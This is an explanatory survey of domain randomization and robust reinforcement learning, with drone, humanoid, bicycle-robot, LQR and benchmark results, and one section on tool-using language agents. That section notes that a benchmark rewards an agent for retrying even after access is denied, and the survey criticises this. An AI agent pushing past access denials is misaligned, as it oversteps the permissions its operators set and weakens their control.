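Broader training alone did not make simulated scores a more reliable guide to real flight. The team repeated every flight in simulation from the same starting conditions. On the 3-inch drone, the general policy scored 20 points lower in reality than in simulation, while the 30 per cent specialist scored only 7 points lower. On the 5-inch drone, the differences were 16 and 11 points. This may be because mismatched motors resemble the simulator's actual errors more closely than a change in the strength of the whole drone does.

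Counting gates instead of reward changes the comparison on the 5-inch drone, where the general policy passed 46 gates, practically as many as the 10 per cent specialist. Judging by their average speeds, the general policy flew about 94 metres and the specialist about 104. The reward counts metres of progress toward gate centers, so a slower drone on a shorter path can pass as many gates but earn less reward. On the 3-inch drone, the general policy did worse than the specialist on both measures, passing about 20 per cent fewer gates.

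Ferede and colleagues also calculated the fastest possible lap for the 5-inch drone, using a model without air resistance: 1.07 seconds, or 1.53 seconds if the drone had to pass through the center of every gate. The fastest learned policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 seconds in reality. Even the specialists were therefore much slower than the fastest possible lap, partly because the reward did not encourage them to fly close to the gates' edges.

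The general policy cannot observe which drone it is flying, but giving it past observations or the drone's parameters did not clearly improve its score in the randomized simulator. Ferede and colleagues tried adding up to three past actions or past states to its inputs, in some versions spaced a tenth of a second apart. They also tried adding the parameters, either exactly or with some noise. They did not expect this result and suggest that longer training, different settings or another way of presenting the parameters might change it.

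### A humanoid, a balancing drone and a bicycle

The best range also lay in the middle for a walking humanoid 1.8 metres tall. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, compared three ranges while choosing a baseline for their own method, which disturbs the joint torques. Some of the settings and the resulting errors in forward speed were:

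| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of each body part, relative to nominal | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Largest delay | 5 ms | 10 ms | 15 ms |
| Error in forward speed | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

The randomization range made little difference to how well the robot walked sideways or turned. Cha and colleagues attribute the weaker results of very wide ranges to conservative behavior. The narrow range did worst even though the tests used the robot's nominal parameters, probably because the policies were trained in one physics simulator and tested in another. The team selected the reference range for its good results, so its lead may be partly luck.

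A simulated test with a quadrotor balancing an upright pendulum is harder to interpret. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained one policy with fixed parameters and another with masses, inertias and motor response times varied by up to 10 per cent. During training, the randomized policy scored 398, 7 per cent less than the fixed policy's 428. In 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the randomized policy scored 643 and the fixed one 440.

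Haridevan and colleagues conclude that randomization made the policy learn more conservatively but generalize better. But each policy trained in its own world, so their training scores aren't directly comparable. The fixed policy also scored no worse in the varied test worlds than it had during training, so the variation may not explain why it did worse than the randomized policy, which may have learned to balance better. Testing both policies with the nominal parameters would show whether randomization reduced performance there, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

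*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies for riding mountain-bike trails, one trained with randomization and sensor noise and one trained without either. It ran both in simulation with randomization switched off. The unrandomized policy averaged 2.6 metres per second and the randomized one 2.7. On the easiest trails, 95 per cent of robots survived with the unrandomized policy and 94 per cent with the randomized one. On the hardest, the figures were 88 and 78 per cent.

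Randomization therefore did not reduce speed in this test, but it nearly doubled the failure rate on the hardest trails, from 12 to 22 per cent. Jenelten and colleagues call the survival rates comparable and trained each policy only once, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The benefit is much clearer, because policies trained without randomization made the real robot vibrate violently and fall at once.

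Varying the trail reduced performance more than varying the physics. Jenelten and colleagues trained their outdoor policy on 1,000 randomly generated trail sections totalling more than 46 kilometres. On a real trail in Zurich, it averaged 3.26 metres per second over six selected runs. A specialist trained on a scan of the upper part of that trail averaged 5.57 metres per second in simulation and always reached the end. The team reports this as a 1.7-fold gain and concludes that "Generalization costs speed".

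The comparison mixes simulated and real results. On an indoor circuit, the general policy was 11 per cent slower in reality than in simulation. If the same slowdown applied outdoors, the specialist's advantage would be about 1.5-fold. The team also tuned the general policy for speeds of 3 to 5 metres per second so that it would survive on a real trail.

In simulation, the specialist seemed to have memorized the critical turns, probably from nearby landmarks. It could avoid slalom poles too thin to appear in its height map, while the general policy crashed into them. Between the scan and the outdoor tests, someone rebuilt the slalom section, replacing the poles with a series of waves. The team never ran the specialist on the real trail, where the turns it had memorized for that section would have been wrong.

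The policy trained on random trails is itself the specialist when compared with an earlier policy for the same robot, which was trained for driving in general and steered by a person. The earlier policy averaged about 1.36 metres per second on the upper part of the trail, and the random-trail policy was 2.3 times faster there. Jenelten and colleagues credit both the more suitable training terrain and the removal of the steering commands. They write that training for every kind of driving had given too little practice in the skills that racing requires.

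### Why some losses are larger than others

Lee's lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) attribute the trade-off mainly to caution. A policy that must work under very different conditions may prefer actions that are safe in all of them, and so behave cautiously even on the nominal robot.

A vehicle taking a corner shows how this happens. Suppose it earns its speed if it stays below the limit at which it would slide off, and nothing if it exceeds the limit. The limit is 8 metres per second on average but varies from world to world. A specialist drives at the limit, while a policy without information about the limit must choose one speed v for all worlds and earns

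v × probability that the limit is at least v.

If every limit in the range is equally likely, the best choices are as follows.

| Range of limits | Best single speed | Average score | Loss to specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 m/s | 7 m/s | 7 | 12.5% |
| 6–10 m/s | 6 m/s | 6 | 25% |
| 4–12 m/s | 6 m/s | 4.5 | 44% |

With the two narrower ranges, the best single policy keeps to the slipperiest world's speed limit in every world. With the widest range, it does better by going faster and crashing in a quarter of the worlds. The loss would be small if exceeding the limit caused only a short delay, so we should expect larger losses in racing or balancing than in tasks where a robot can recover from a mistake.

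A cautious policy can fly as fast as a specialist and still pass fewer gates. In the simulated flights that matched the real ones, the general drone policy averaged 8.6 metres per second on the 3-inch drone, and the 10 per cent specialist averaged 8.5. But the general policy passed only 42 gates to the specialist's 46, so it must have taken a longer route between gates.

A broad policy may also need a larger network. The general drone policy had to store behavior for a range of drones in 10,000 weights, the same number each specialist had for one drone. A network can reuse most of its weights across worlds that require similar behavior, but if the worlds require conflicting behavior and the network has too few weights, improving in one world makes it worse in another.

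Even with a large enough network, training may not produce a good broad policy in the time available, as happened when Tiboni and colleagues trained a robot arm on the full range from the start. When every policy is trained for the same number of steps, as in the drone study, some of the broad policy's loss may therefore come from too little training. Such a comparison is useful in practice when training time is fixed, but it doesn't show how good a broad policy could become.

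A policy also loses more when it cannot observe which environment it is in, though memory can recover much of this loss, as it did for Rapid Motor Adaptation. Lee warns that implausible combinations of parameters, such as a heavy robot with the inertia of a light one, can make this worse by teaching a policy to ignore differences that matter.

### Language agents with unreliable tools

The same trade-off could arise outside physics simulations, in language models that act as agents and call outside programs, known as tools, to look up information or carry out a task. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats the gap between tidy training examples and untidy use as a reality gap, and applies domain randomization to it.

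Their benchmark starts with 199 tasks, each requiring the model to choose a tool and fill in its parameters. It then applies 22 kinds of disturbance, which produce 3,522 further test cases. They fall into these groups:

- **Noisy wording:** typing errors in the request, or reworded requests and tool descriptions.
- **Distractors:** an extra tool that has the same name as the correct one but wrong or missing details, or a similar tool that does the wrong job.
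- **Misleading labels:** descriptions and names that make the wrong tool look cheaper or faster.
- **Failing tools:** an error in response to the model's first call, such as a timeout, after which the model has another chance.

Zhou and colleagues started with a 3-billion-parameter model and an existing reinforcement learning recipe that uses about 4,000 clean examples. They replaced every clean example with a disturbed one from the first three groups and changed nothing else. They left out failing tools because the recipe trains on fixed examples without running tools. The table compares the resulting model with the one trained on clean examples. The accuracies for the four groups are calculated from the published drops.

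| Test cases | Trained on clean examples | Trained on disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Noisy wording | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Distractors | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading labels | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Failing tools | 32.3% | 41.2% |
| All disturbed cases | 40.4% | 46.3% |

Training on disturbed examples improved accuracy on disturbed cases by 6 percentage points without a measurable loss on clean ones. With only 199 clean tasks, each accuracy measurement on them has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed. A relative loss of 18 per cent, like the general policy's on the 3-inch drone, would have been about 11 points and probably noticeable.

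However, the clean-trained model was hardly a specialist, so there was little to lose. The model already solved 60.8 per cent of the clean tasks before either kind of training, and the clean examples raised this by only 3 points, less than the margin of error. A model that learned to solve the clean tasks entirely from those examples might lose more if disturbed examples replaced them.

The disturbances also seldom require different behavior. A typing error or a misleading label does not change which tool is correct, and the text the model receives contains everything it needs, so the same behavior can be right in both clean and disturbed cases. Different drones, however, need different motor commands at the same position and speed. The trade-off seems to depend more on whether the worlds require different actions, and whether the policy can tell them apart, than on whether they are physical.

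The improvement on failing tools is more surprising, because the model never trained on them. Training on difficult inputs closed about 27 per cent of the gap between clean tasks and tasks with a failing tool. The clean-trained model failed 808 of the failing-tool cases, including 380 where it gave up without making another call. The model trained on difficult inputs failed 702 and gave up in only about 240. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this training made the model more persistent. The benchmark rewards persistence even when the error means that access was denied, although an agent in real use should sometimes stop and ask for permission.

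Distractors were the exception, since training on them brought no improvement. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to distinguish tools with the same name. Results from MUA-RL, a family of larger models trained by others, fit this explanation. Distractors lowered accuracy by 15.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 9.0 points at 14 billion, but did not lower it at 32 billion. Even in the largest of these models, however, misleading labels still lowered accuracy by about 40 points.

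### What better training could recover

To separate the losses that training could remove from those it could not, consider four average returns over the same range of worlds:

- V_told is the best possible average if the policy is told which world it is in.
- V_memory is the best possible average if it is not told but can remember everything it observes.
- V_network is the best average that the chosen network could reach.
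- V_trained is the average that training actually reached.

For a network that isn't told its world, none of these can be higher than the one before it, so the average loss against perfect specialists is

(V_told − V_memory) + (V_memory − V_network) + (V_network − V_trained).

In the two-world example from the introduction, V_told is 4.74 and V_memory is 4.29. A network without memory can reach at most 2.37, so even a perfectly trained one loses 2.37 relative to V_told. Its lack of memory accounts for 1.92 of that loss. The remaining 0.45 comes from not knowing which world it is in, and no network or training method can recover that part while the range and the sensors stay the same.

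Engineers can estimate these parts by giving the policy the true parameters. With those, a large enough network could act as the right specialist in every world, so any remaining loss must come from the network or its training. Ferede and colleagues tried this in the randomized simulator and saw no clear gain. The drone policy's loss of about a fifth is therefore probably not an unavoidable result of flying an unknown drone. More training or a different network might recover much of it, though nobody has yet shown this for these drones.

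LocoFormer nearly matched its specialists after a few seconds of practice, but removing a removable loss this way can take an impractical amount of computing. For tasks that need precision, Lee recommends measuring first and randomizing only over what remains uncertain, which is less demanding. This also reduces the inherent loss, because the policy has fewer environments to tell apart.

On the bicycle trail, more of the loss is inherent. The robot's height map reaches only about 3 metres ahead, which the specialist would cover in about half a second at its average speed. The specialist could ride that fast because it had already practised every bend. A policy new to the trail cannot know what lies beyond its view, however long it has trained. To ride safely at the same speed, it would need longer-range sensors or a map of the trail.

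## Whether average-case or worst-case training protects better

When a single policy can't match the specialist in every world, engineers must choose between large losses in a few rare worlds and smaller losses in almost all of them. Average-case and worst-case training can be compared most clearly in linear quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, and the cost is a weighted sum of the squares of the state and action.

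### Three controllers from the same data

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study a system whose parameters θ are unknown. An engineer runs N experiments with random inputs, fits an estimate, and calculates a confidence region G that very probably contains θ. If C(K, θ) is the long-run cost of controller K in system θ, the engineer can use the data in three ways:

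- **Certainty equivalence** minimises the cost at the estimate.
- **Domain randomization** minimises the average of C(K, θ), with θ drawn uniformly from G.
- **Robust control** minimises the largest value over G of C(K, θ) − C(K_θ, θ), where K_θ is the best controller for θ.

This version of robust control minimises the largest regret, not the highest cost. Fujinami and colleagues chose it because it simplifies the analysis.

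In one example, the state x follows next x = ax + u + noise, where u is the control input, and the cost per step is x² + 1000u². The true a is 1.05, but the estimate is 1.01. A controller u = −kx stabilizes the system only if a − k lies between −1 and 1. The k that minimizes cost for the estimated a is 0.042. In the real system a − k is then 1.008, so the state grows without limit.

Suppose the confidence region runs from 0.97 to 1.05. With a noise variance of 1, a stable controller's cost per step is (1 + 1000k²)/(1 − (a − k)²). The table compares the designs using this formula and adds one that minimises the highest cost.

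| Design | k | Cost if a = 0.97 | If a = 1.01 | If a = 1.05 | Average cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 0.042 | 20 | 44 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |
| Domain randomization | 0.071 | 32 | 51 | 145 | 60.9 | 33 |
| Smallest largest regret | 0.076 | 34 | 53 | 132 | 61.3 | 20 |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 0.106 | 48 | 67 | 112 | 71.1 | 34 |

Domain randomization optimises only an average, but it keeps every system in the region stable because the average would be infinite if the controller were unstable over any part of the region with nonzero probability. Average-case training can therefore produce a very cautious controller if failure is penalised heavily enough. Minimising the largest regret raises the average cost by less than 1 per cent here and cuts the largest regret by two fifths. Minimising the worst-case cost raises the average cost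 by 17 per cent.

### What more data changes

Fujinami and colleagues give an upper bound on each controller's excess cost, which is how much more it costs in the real system than the best possible controller. For large N, and leaving out constant factors, the main terms are:

| Design | Excess cost | Data needed before the bound applies |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
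| Domain randomization | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹ × max(‖B‖, 1)¹⁶ |
| Robust control | d‖HF⁻¹‖/N | The larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |

Here H measures how sharply the cost rises when the controller is designed for slightly wrong parameters, F measures how much information one experiment gives about those parameters, and d is the number of unknown parameters. The trace, tr, adds the contributions of all the parameters, whereas the robust bound multiplies the largest contribution by d. If three parameters contribute 5, 1 and 0, the first two bounds are 6/N and the robust one is 15/N. Wagenmaker and colleagues showed earlier that no method can improve on the trace term by more than a constant factor.

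Domain randomization achieves this rate only if its range narrows as data accumulate. Its bound includes a term proportional to the variance of the randomized parameters, and with a fixed range that term never disappears. This fits Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum results, where a fixed range around a good estimate only did harm. If the range matches the confidence region, whose width shrinks as 1/√N, four times as much data halves the range and quarters the variance.

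The last column omits factors common to all three designs. P describes the cost of the best controller for the real system, and B describes how strongly actions affect the state. The radius r is how far the parameters can vary around their true values while a controller designed for one set of values still stabilises the system under all the others. In the example with a = 1.05, a general theorem guarantees an r of only 2 × 10⁻¹³, but a direct calculation gives 0.75. Using the calculated value reduces the 1/r² term from about 10²⁵ to 1.8, so robust control may have a usable guarantee long before the other designs.

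These results compare upper bounds, so they do not prove that robust control is slower than domain randomization or certainty equivalence, though Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that it is. They do prove that domain randomization reaches the best possible rate and that robust control's excess cost shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, where earlier analyses gave only 1/√N. They also conjecture that domain randomization needs less data than certainty equivalence to become reliable, but the data requirement they can prove is larger for domain randomization. They could not rule out that a controller optimized for average performance over a wide region does very badly near the true parameters and well elsewhere.

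Simulations support both conjectures. On a system with three state variables and 18 unknown parameters, the team repeated the procedure 500 times for each amount of data. Domain randomization and robust control both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilise the system. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. On a pendulum, domain randomization also did better than certainty equivalence when data were scarce, but the team did not test robust control there.

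### Computing the controllers

Average-case controllers are also easier to compute. The robust design requires solving matrix inequalities, which becomes slow for large systems, whereas domain randomization needs only gradients from sampled systems. In their experiments, Fujinami and colleagues drew a fixed set of systems and updated the controller using the average gradient over those it currently stabilised, though they had no proof that this method converges.

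Engineers who train robots usually draw new simulated worlds throughout training. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) proves that gradient descent with new systems at every step gets as close as desired to the controller with the lowest average cost, with high probability. The proof requires an initial controller that already stabilises every system and is fairly close to optimal, and the systems must be nearly identical. If the best controller's cost is 10, their parameters can differ by at most about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The authors call this kind of condition very restrictive.

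Their experiment went far beyond that limit, varying the length of a cart-pole's pole from 0.2 to 0.8 metres. Across 1,000 trials, drawing eight new systems at every step gave lower and more consistent costs than reusing the same eight, and took only 22 per cent longer. This supports the usual practice, although the theorem doesn't cover this case.

Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, give a method that keeps every sampled system stable throughout. It evaluates the current controller in each system, calculates an improved controller for the whole sample, and moves only part of the way towards it. They prove that a small enough step always preserves stability and, if the cost varies smoothly, lowers the average cost. Their proof of fast convergence to the best controller assumes that the cost has no flat regions away from the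 minimum, an assumption they do not prove in general.

### What the benchmarks found

For neural networks, the evidence comes mainly from simulated robots. Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3, which searches for the worst fixed parameters, with domain randomization on 19 tasks, testing each policy on a grid of up to 1,000 worlds. M2TD3 had the higher worst-case score on 13 tasks, and domain randomization had the higher average score on 13. Each method therefore usually did better on the measure it was trained for, but the other method beat it on that measure in six tasks, about a third of the total.

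Domain randomization had the better worst-case performance on six tasks. Two of them had deliberately small parameter ranges, and on those it also had the higher average. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimising the worst case is less stable than optimising an average. When the simulated environments differ little, worst-case training offers little benefit, so any instability is more likely to outweigh it.

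The learning algorithm mattered as much as the objective. M2TD3 and domain randomization both used TD3. A version of M2TD3 built on DDPG, an older algorithm, had a lower worst-case score than domain randomization on 12 of the 19 tasks. RARL, which trains a second network as an adversary, did worse than domain randomization on 18 tasks, but it also used DDPG, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its adversary.

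Comparing the DDPG version of M2TD3 with M3DDPG, another worst-case method built on DDPG, is a fairer test of the adversary's strength. M3DDPG lets the adversary choose new parameters at every step, while the DDPG version of M2TD3 keeps them fixed for an episode. M3DDPG had the lower worst-case score on 17 tasks, which is consistent with the objection that guarding against step-by-step changes makes a policy too conservative when the real parameters stay constant.

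Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) introduced the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (*RRLS*), a set of standard tasks for such comparisons. They built every method on TD3 and trained each ten times for 5 million steps. They varied three parameters in each task, mostly masses and friction. The table gives total rewards, which are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Worst case: domain randomization | Worst case: M2TD3 | Worst case: RARL | Average: domain randomization | Average: M2TD3 | Average: RARL |
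|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking (Ant) | 20 | 2,323 | 960 | 7,501 | 5,577 | 4,651 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 2,211 | 2,032 | −212 | 6,170 | 4,001 | 207 |
| One-legged hopping | 245 | 274 | 170 | 1,688 | 1,193 | 276 |
| Standing up from the floor | 64,887 | 71,901 | 67,822 | 110,940 | 109,598 | 104,765 |
| Two-legged walking | 1,318 | 2,214 | 360 | 4,611 | 4,311 | 2,493 |

M2TD3 had the best worst-case score on four of the five tasks, and domain randomization had the best average on all five. Domain randomization also had a better worst-case score than RARL at running, hopping and two-legged walking, so training against an adversary does not guarantee better protection. On those three tasks, RARL's average was also lower than that of ordinary TD3 trained in a single environment.

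Results varied so much between training runs that M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomization is clear only for the four-legged robot. Domain randomization's lead in average score is clear for that robot and for the running and hopping tasks. The benchmark also uses extreme parameter ranges, such as a hopper torso mass of 0.1 to 3.0, which excludes the standard value of 3.53. Its worst environment may therefore be one that no engineer would expect to encounter.

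### Building a robust policy from specialists

The apparent trade-off may partly reflect the difficulty of training one network against a moving adversary. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, avoid this with a method called IWOCS:

1. Train a specialist in one world, using ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Search the uncertainty set for the world where the current policy does worst.
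3. Train another specialist in that world.
4. Combine the specialists into one policy. In each state, consider those that have enough relevant experience, and follow the one that predicts the lowest return.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the search finds no worse world or the training budget runs out.

The method checks how well a model trained in each specialist's world predicted the latest movement, to decide whether that specialist's experience is relevant. If every prediction was poor, the method switches to a policy trained with domain randomization.

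The table converts the published scores to total rewards. The figures for the other two methods are those of Tanabe and colleagues.

| Task and number of varied parameters | Worst case: domain randomization | Worst case: M2TD3 | Worst case: IWOCS | Average: domain randomization | Average: M2TD3 | Average: IWOCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking, 2 | 1,640 | 4,130 | 900 | 6,320 | 5,440 | 5,530 |
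| Running, 3 | 1,090 | 930 | 250 | 5,540 | 3,790 | 6,190 |
| One-legged hopping, 2 | 468 | 533 | 3,268 | 1,890 | 2,510 | 3,730 |
| Balancing a pole, 2 | 57 | 356 | 1,000 | 918 | 613 | 1,000 |
| Two-legged walking, 3 | 1,320 | 1,940 | 3,890 | 4,480 | 4,270 | 5,860 |

IWOCS beat both other methods on worst-case score in six of the 11 tasks and on average score in nine. In pole balancing, domain randomization scored 918 on average but 57 in the worst case, which shows that a good average can hide a failure. IWOCS avoided this failure without lowering the average.

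IWOCS's advantage may not come only from its worst-case objective. It also uses SAC instead of TD3 and stores several networks instead of one. Its check on the latest movement gives it evidence about which world it is in. The other policies don't have this evidence, so part of the advantage may come from adaptation. IWOCS took about twice as long to run as plain SAC with the same number of training steps.

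These benchmarks date from 2022 and 2024, and newer algorithms, such as the PDTS method described earlier, may rank differently.

### Objectives between the average and the worst case

Engineers don't have to choose either extreme. EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs the policy in many random worlds and updates it using only the worst fraction ε of the episodes. The objective, known as conditional value at risk, is

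maximise E[return | return is among the lowest fraction ε].

With ε = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as ε approaches zero it approaches the worst case. The bold policy, which earns 100 in 99 worlds and loses 1,000 in one, averages −10 over the worst tenth of worlds, so the cautious policy, which always earns 85, does better. The cautious policy does better for any ε below about 73 per cent.

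This objective also equals the lowest average return that an adversary can cause by changing the probabilities of the worlds, if it can multiply none of them by more than 1/ε. Setting ε = 0.1 therefore protects against a bad world being ten times as likely as the engineer assumed. But training then ignores nine episodes out of ten, and if a tenth of the worlds are too hard for any policy, the policy may learn from little else.

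Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, introduce pessimism through the value network instead. An ordinary value network learns to predict the mean return by minimising the squared error. Theirs predicts an expectile, the number m that minimises

E[α × (shortfall of m below the outcome)² + (1 − α) × (excess of m above the outcome)²].

With α = 0.5, m is the mean. A smaller α penalises overestimates more, which lowers m. For an action that leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.9 and to 0 otherwise, m is 9 at α = 0.5, 8.6 at 0.4 and 7.9 at 0.3. An agent choosing between this action and a guaranteed 8.5 would take the gamble at α = 0.4 but not at 0.3.

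Clavier and colleagues prove that using expectiles in the Bellman equation solves a robust MDP in which an adversary can change the relative odds of two outcomes by a factor of at most (1 − α)/α, or about 2.3 for α = 0.3. The method changes only the formula for the value network's error, so it needs no second network or search for bad worlds.

Combined with domain randomization, the method had a higher worst-case score than M2TD3 on nine of 15 tasks and a higher average on 14. It had a higher worst-case score than plain domain randomization on ten tasks and a higher average on eight. Many of these differences were small, and the team tuned α for each task. Their automatic way of choosing α doesn't work with domain randomization, because a low score might come from a difficult world instead of a poor α.

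SPiDR (2025) applies pessimism only to safety. The policy still maximises average reward over the randomized worlds, but it must satisfy a constraint of the form

average safety cost + penalty for uncertainty ≤ safety budget.

The penalty is added to the expected number of falls, and it is higher where the simulated worlds disagree about what an action will do. Suppose the limit is ten falls in 100 runs. A fast gait with four expected falls and a penalty of eight totals 12 and breaks the limit, while a slower gait with six expected falls and a penalty of two totals eight and meets it. Where the worlds agree, the robot can still move as fast as the average reward favors. The robot therefore doesn't give up speed to guard against worlds that would only slow it down, but the engineer must be able to measure danger separately from reward.

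### Data, recovery and the odds

Engineers have little reason to use worst-case training when they have plenty of measurements. The environments still consistent with the data are so alike that both objectives select similar policies, and the average is easier to optimise. With few measurements, a policy that relies on the estimate may fail completely, so some protection is worthwhile even if it slows the machine. Fujinami and colleagues' simulations suggest that averaging over the confidence region often provides enough protection, but only robust control has been proven to have an advantage with little data.

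The right reward penalty for a failure depends partly on whether the failure is recoverable. If a fallen robot can stand up again, its owner can set a penalty for the lost time and train for average performance. A suitable penalty is harder to choose when the fall could injure someone, and a separate safety limit or a worst-case objective may express the owner's goal better.

The choice also depends on the number of robots. A company that runs 1,000 robots with the bold policy from the earlier example, each in an independently drawn world, can expect about 990 to earn 100 each and ten to lose 1,000 each. The expected total is 89,000, compared with 85,000 for the cautious policy. The owner of one robot can't spread the risk this way, and neither can the company if a single cause, such as an icy morning, puts the whole fleet in the bad world at once.

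Average-case training also depends on how likely the bad world is. The bold policy loses its lead once that probability reaches 1.4 per cent. An engineer relying on trials alone would need about 220 in a row without encountering the bad world, each in independently chosen real conditions, to be 95 per cent confident that the probability is lower than that. An engineer who can't run that many has reason to choose a smaller ε or to guard against the worst case.

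## When the real world lies outside the simulated range

The choice between average-case and worst-case training matters only if the real world is one of the simulated worlds or close to one. Chen and colleagues assume that some simulator setting reproduces the real environment. Robust guarantees depend on the uncertainty set containing the real transition probabilities. A policy with memory can recognise only worlds that resemble those it trained in. System identification estimates the parameters of equations that may be wrong.

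### Wrong values and missing mechanisms

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish errors in a simulator's parameters from errors in its model of the physics. Suppose a simulated joint resists motion with a torque of c × speed. If the real c is 3 and the training range is 0 to 2, the engineer can widen the range. But suppose the real joint also acts like a spring with a stiffness of 250 newton metres per radian. When the joint is held still 0.2 radians from its rest position, the spring pulls back with a torque of 50 newton metres. The simulated torque is zero because the speed is zero, so no range for c can reproduce the spring.

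Other parameters may reproduce part of the effect of a missing mechanism. For example, a heavier leg also pulls on a stationary joint, but that pull depends on the leg's angle to the ground, not on the joint's distance from its rest position. The table lists six causes of the reality gap from the catalogue by Aljalbout and colleagues, with an assessment of how far ordinary randomization could cover each.

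| Cause | What the simulator usually leaves out | What wider ranges could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Bending parts | Links flex and vibrate under load | Very little, if the simulated links are rigid |
| Contact | Materials deform, and friction changes with speed | Different friction levels, but not the deformation |
| Battery sag | Voltage drops under load, so the motors weaken | A motor that is always weak, but not one that weakens during a jump |
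| Wear | Stiffness and slack in the joints change over time | The change, if the simulator has a parameter for it |
| Heat | Motors, sensors and batteries behave differently when hot | A constant loss of strength, but not a gradual one |
| Turbulence | Air flow is chaotic and depends on tiny differences | The strength of the gusts, but not their pattern |

Real robots also differ from simulated ones in ways that aren't mechanical. Manufacturers build filters into motor controllers and often don't let users inspect them. Messages between a robot's computers arrive late or get lost, and safety systems stop the real robot in situations where the simulated one would carry on.

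Once engineers add a missing mechanism to the simulator, they can vary its properties like any other parameter. For example, if they know the real system contains a spring, they can simulate it and vary its stiffness.

### What the theory says about coverage

For continuous ranges, the first term in Chen and colleagues' upper bound on regret is C/p. Here C is an upper bound on the regret of a simpler comparison policy, and p is the probability of drawing a world within distance ε of the real one. Suppose the real friction coefficient is 0.5, ε is 0.05, and training draws the coefficient uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6. Half the draws are close enough, so the first term is 2C. If training instead draws from 0.2 to 1.0, only an eighth of the draws are close enough, and the term rises to 8C even if C stays the same.

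If the real coefficient is 0.7, the narrow range contains no world that close, so p is zero and the formula gives no limit. The wide range still gives 8C. Widening is therefore worthwhile if the real value may lie outside the narrow range, but it raises the limit much more when there are many parameters. If ten parameters all have to be close to their real values, making each range four times as wide divides p by about a million. Actual losses may grow far more slowly than this upper limit, especially if many of the parameters hardly affect the task.

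If the simulator lacks a real-world mechanism, widening the ranges for mass and friction makes the most realistic simulated worlds rarer and may not add a more realistic one. Chen and colleagues also prove that without their smoothness condition, regret in a large set of worlds can grow in proportion to the length of the episode, even if those worlds share a simple linear structure.

A robust guarantee fails in the same way, because it does not limit losses outside the uncertainty set. In the earlier worked backup, the robust method preferred a safe action worth 8.5 to a risky one worth 9 on the best estimate and 8 in the worst case. Suppose the safe action relies on a part that the designer assumed would never fail, but the part actually fails four times in ten, leaving the robot with nothing. The safe action is then worth 5.1, and the robust policy does worse than one that ignored uncertainty.

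A small miss does limited harm if the task is short. If every real transition probability is within total variation distance η of the same world in the set, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the real return can fall below the guaranteed one by at most

γη/(1 − γ)².

For η = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, this is 0.9 out of a possible 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100, so the guarantee is practically useless. The calculation also requires knowing η, which is difficult if nobody knows what the simulator has left out.

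### Random networks that disturb the joints

Cha and colleagues tried to imitate missing mechanisms without naming them. They rearranged the equations of motion to show that changing any simulator parameter has the same effect as adding a torque at the joints:

simulated forces at the nominal parameters = commanded torque + extra torque(state, parameters).

The simulator's equations fix the form of the extra torque, and ordinary randomization changes only the numbers in it. Cha and colleagues instead generated the torque with a small neural network that takes the robot's state as input. They drew the network's weights at random at the start of each episode and never trained them, so each episode had its own strange but consistent physics. The disturbance could reach 50 newton metres at a joint and 80 newtons on the body. The team left half of the simulated robots undisturbed, which they found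 necessary for learning a proper gait.

The team compared these policies with ones trained by domain randomization and by an older method that adds random noise and offsets to the torques. In the speed tests below, the command was to walk forward at 0.8 metres per second.

| Simulated test | Domain randomization | Random torques | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with nominal joints | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
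| Speed with maximum joint damping and friction | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
| Speed with springs in the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Success within the usual ranges | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Success with the ranges widened by 10% | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |

None of the policies had trained with springs. The domain-randomization policies walked at about half the commanded speed even before the springs were added, so the comparison with the random-torque policies is more informative. The random-torque policies walked almost as fast as the new policies when the joints were nominal, but nearly stopped when springs were added.

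The last two rows cover wrong values rather than a missing mechanism. Domain randomization's failure rate rose from 5.9 to 10.5 per cent, and the new method's rose from 0.3 to 1.6 per cent. The new policies had never trained with varied masses or friction, yet they failed less often than domain randomization within the ranges it had trained on.

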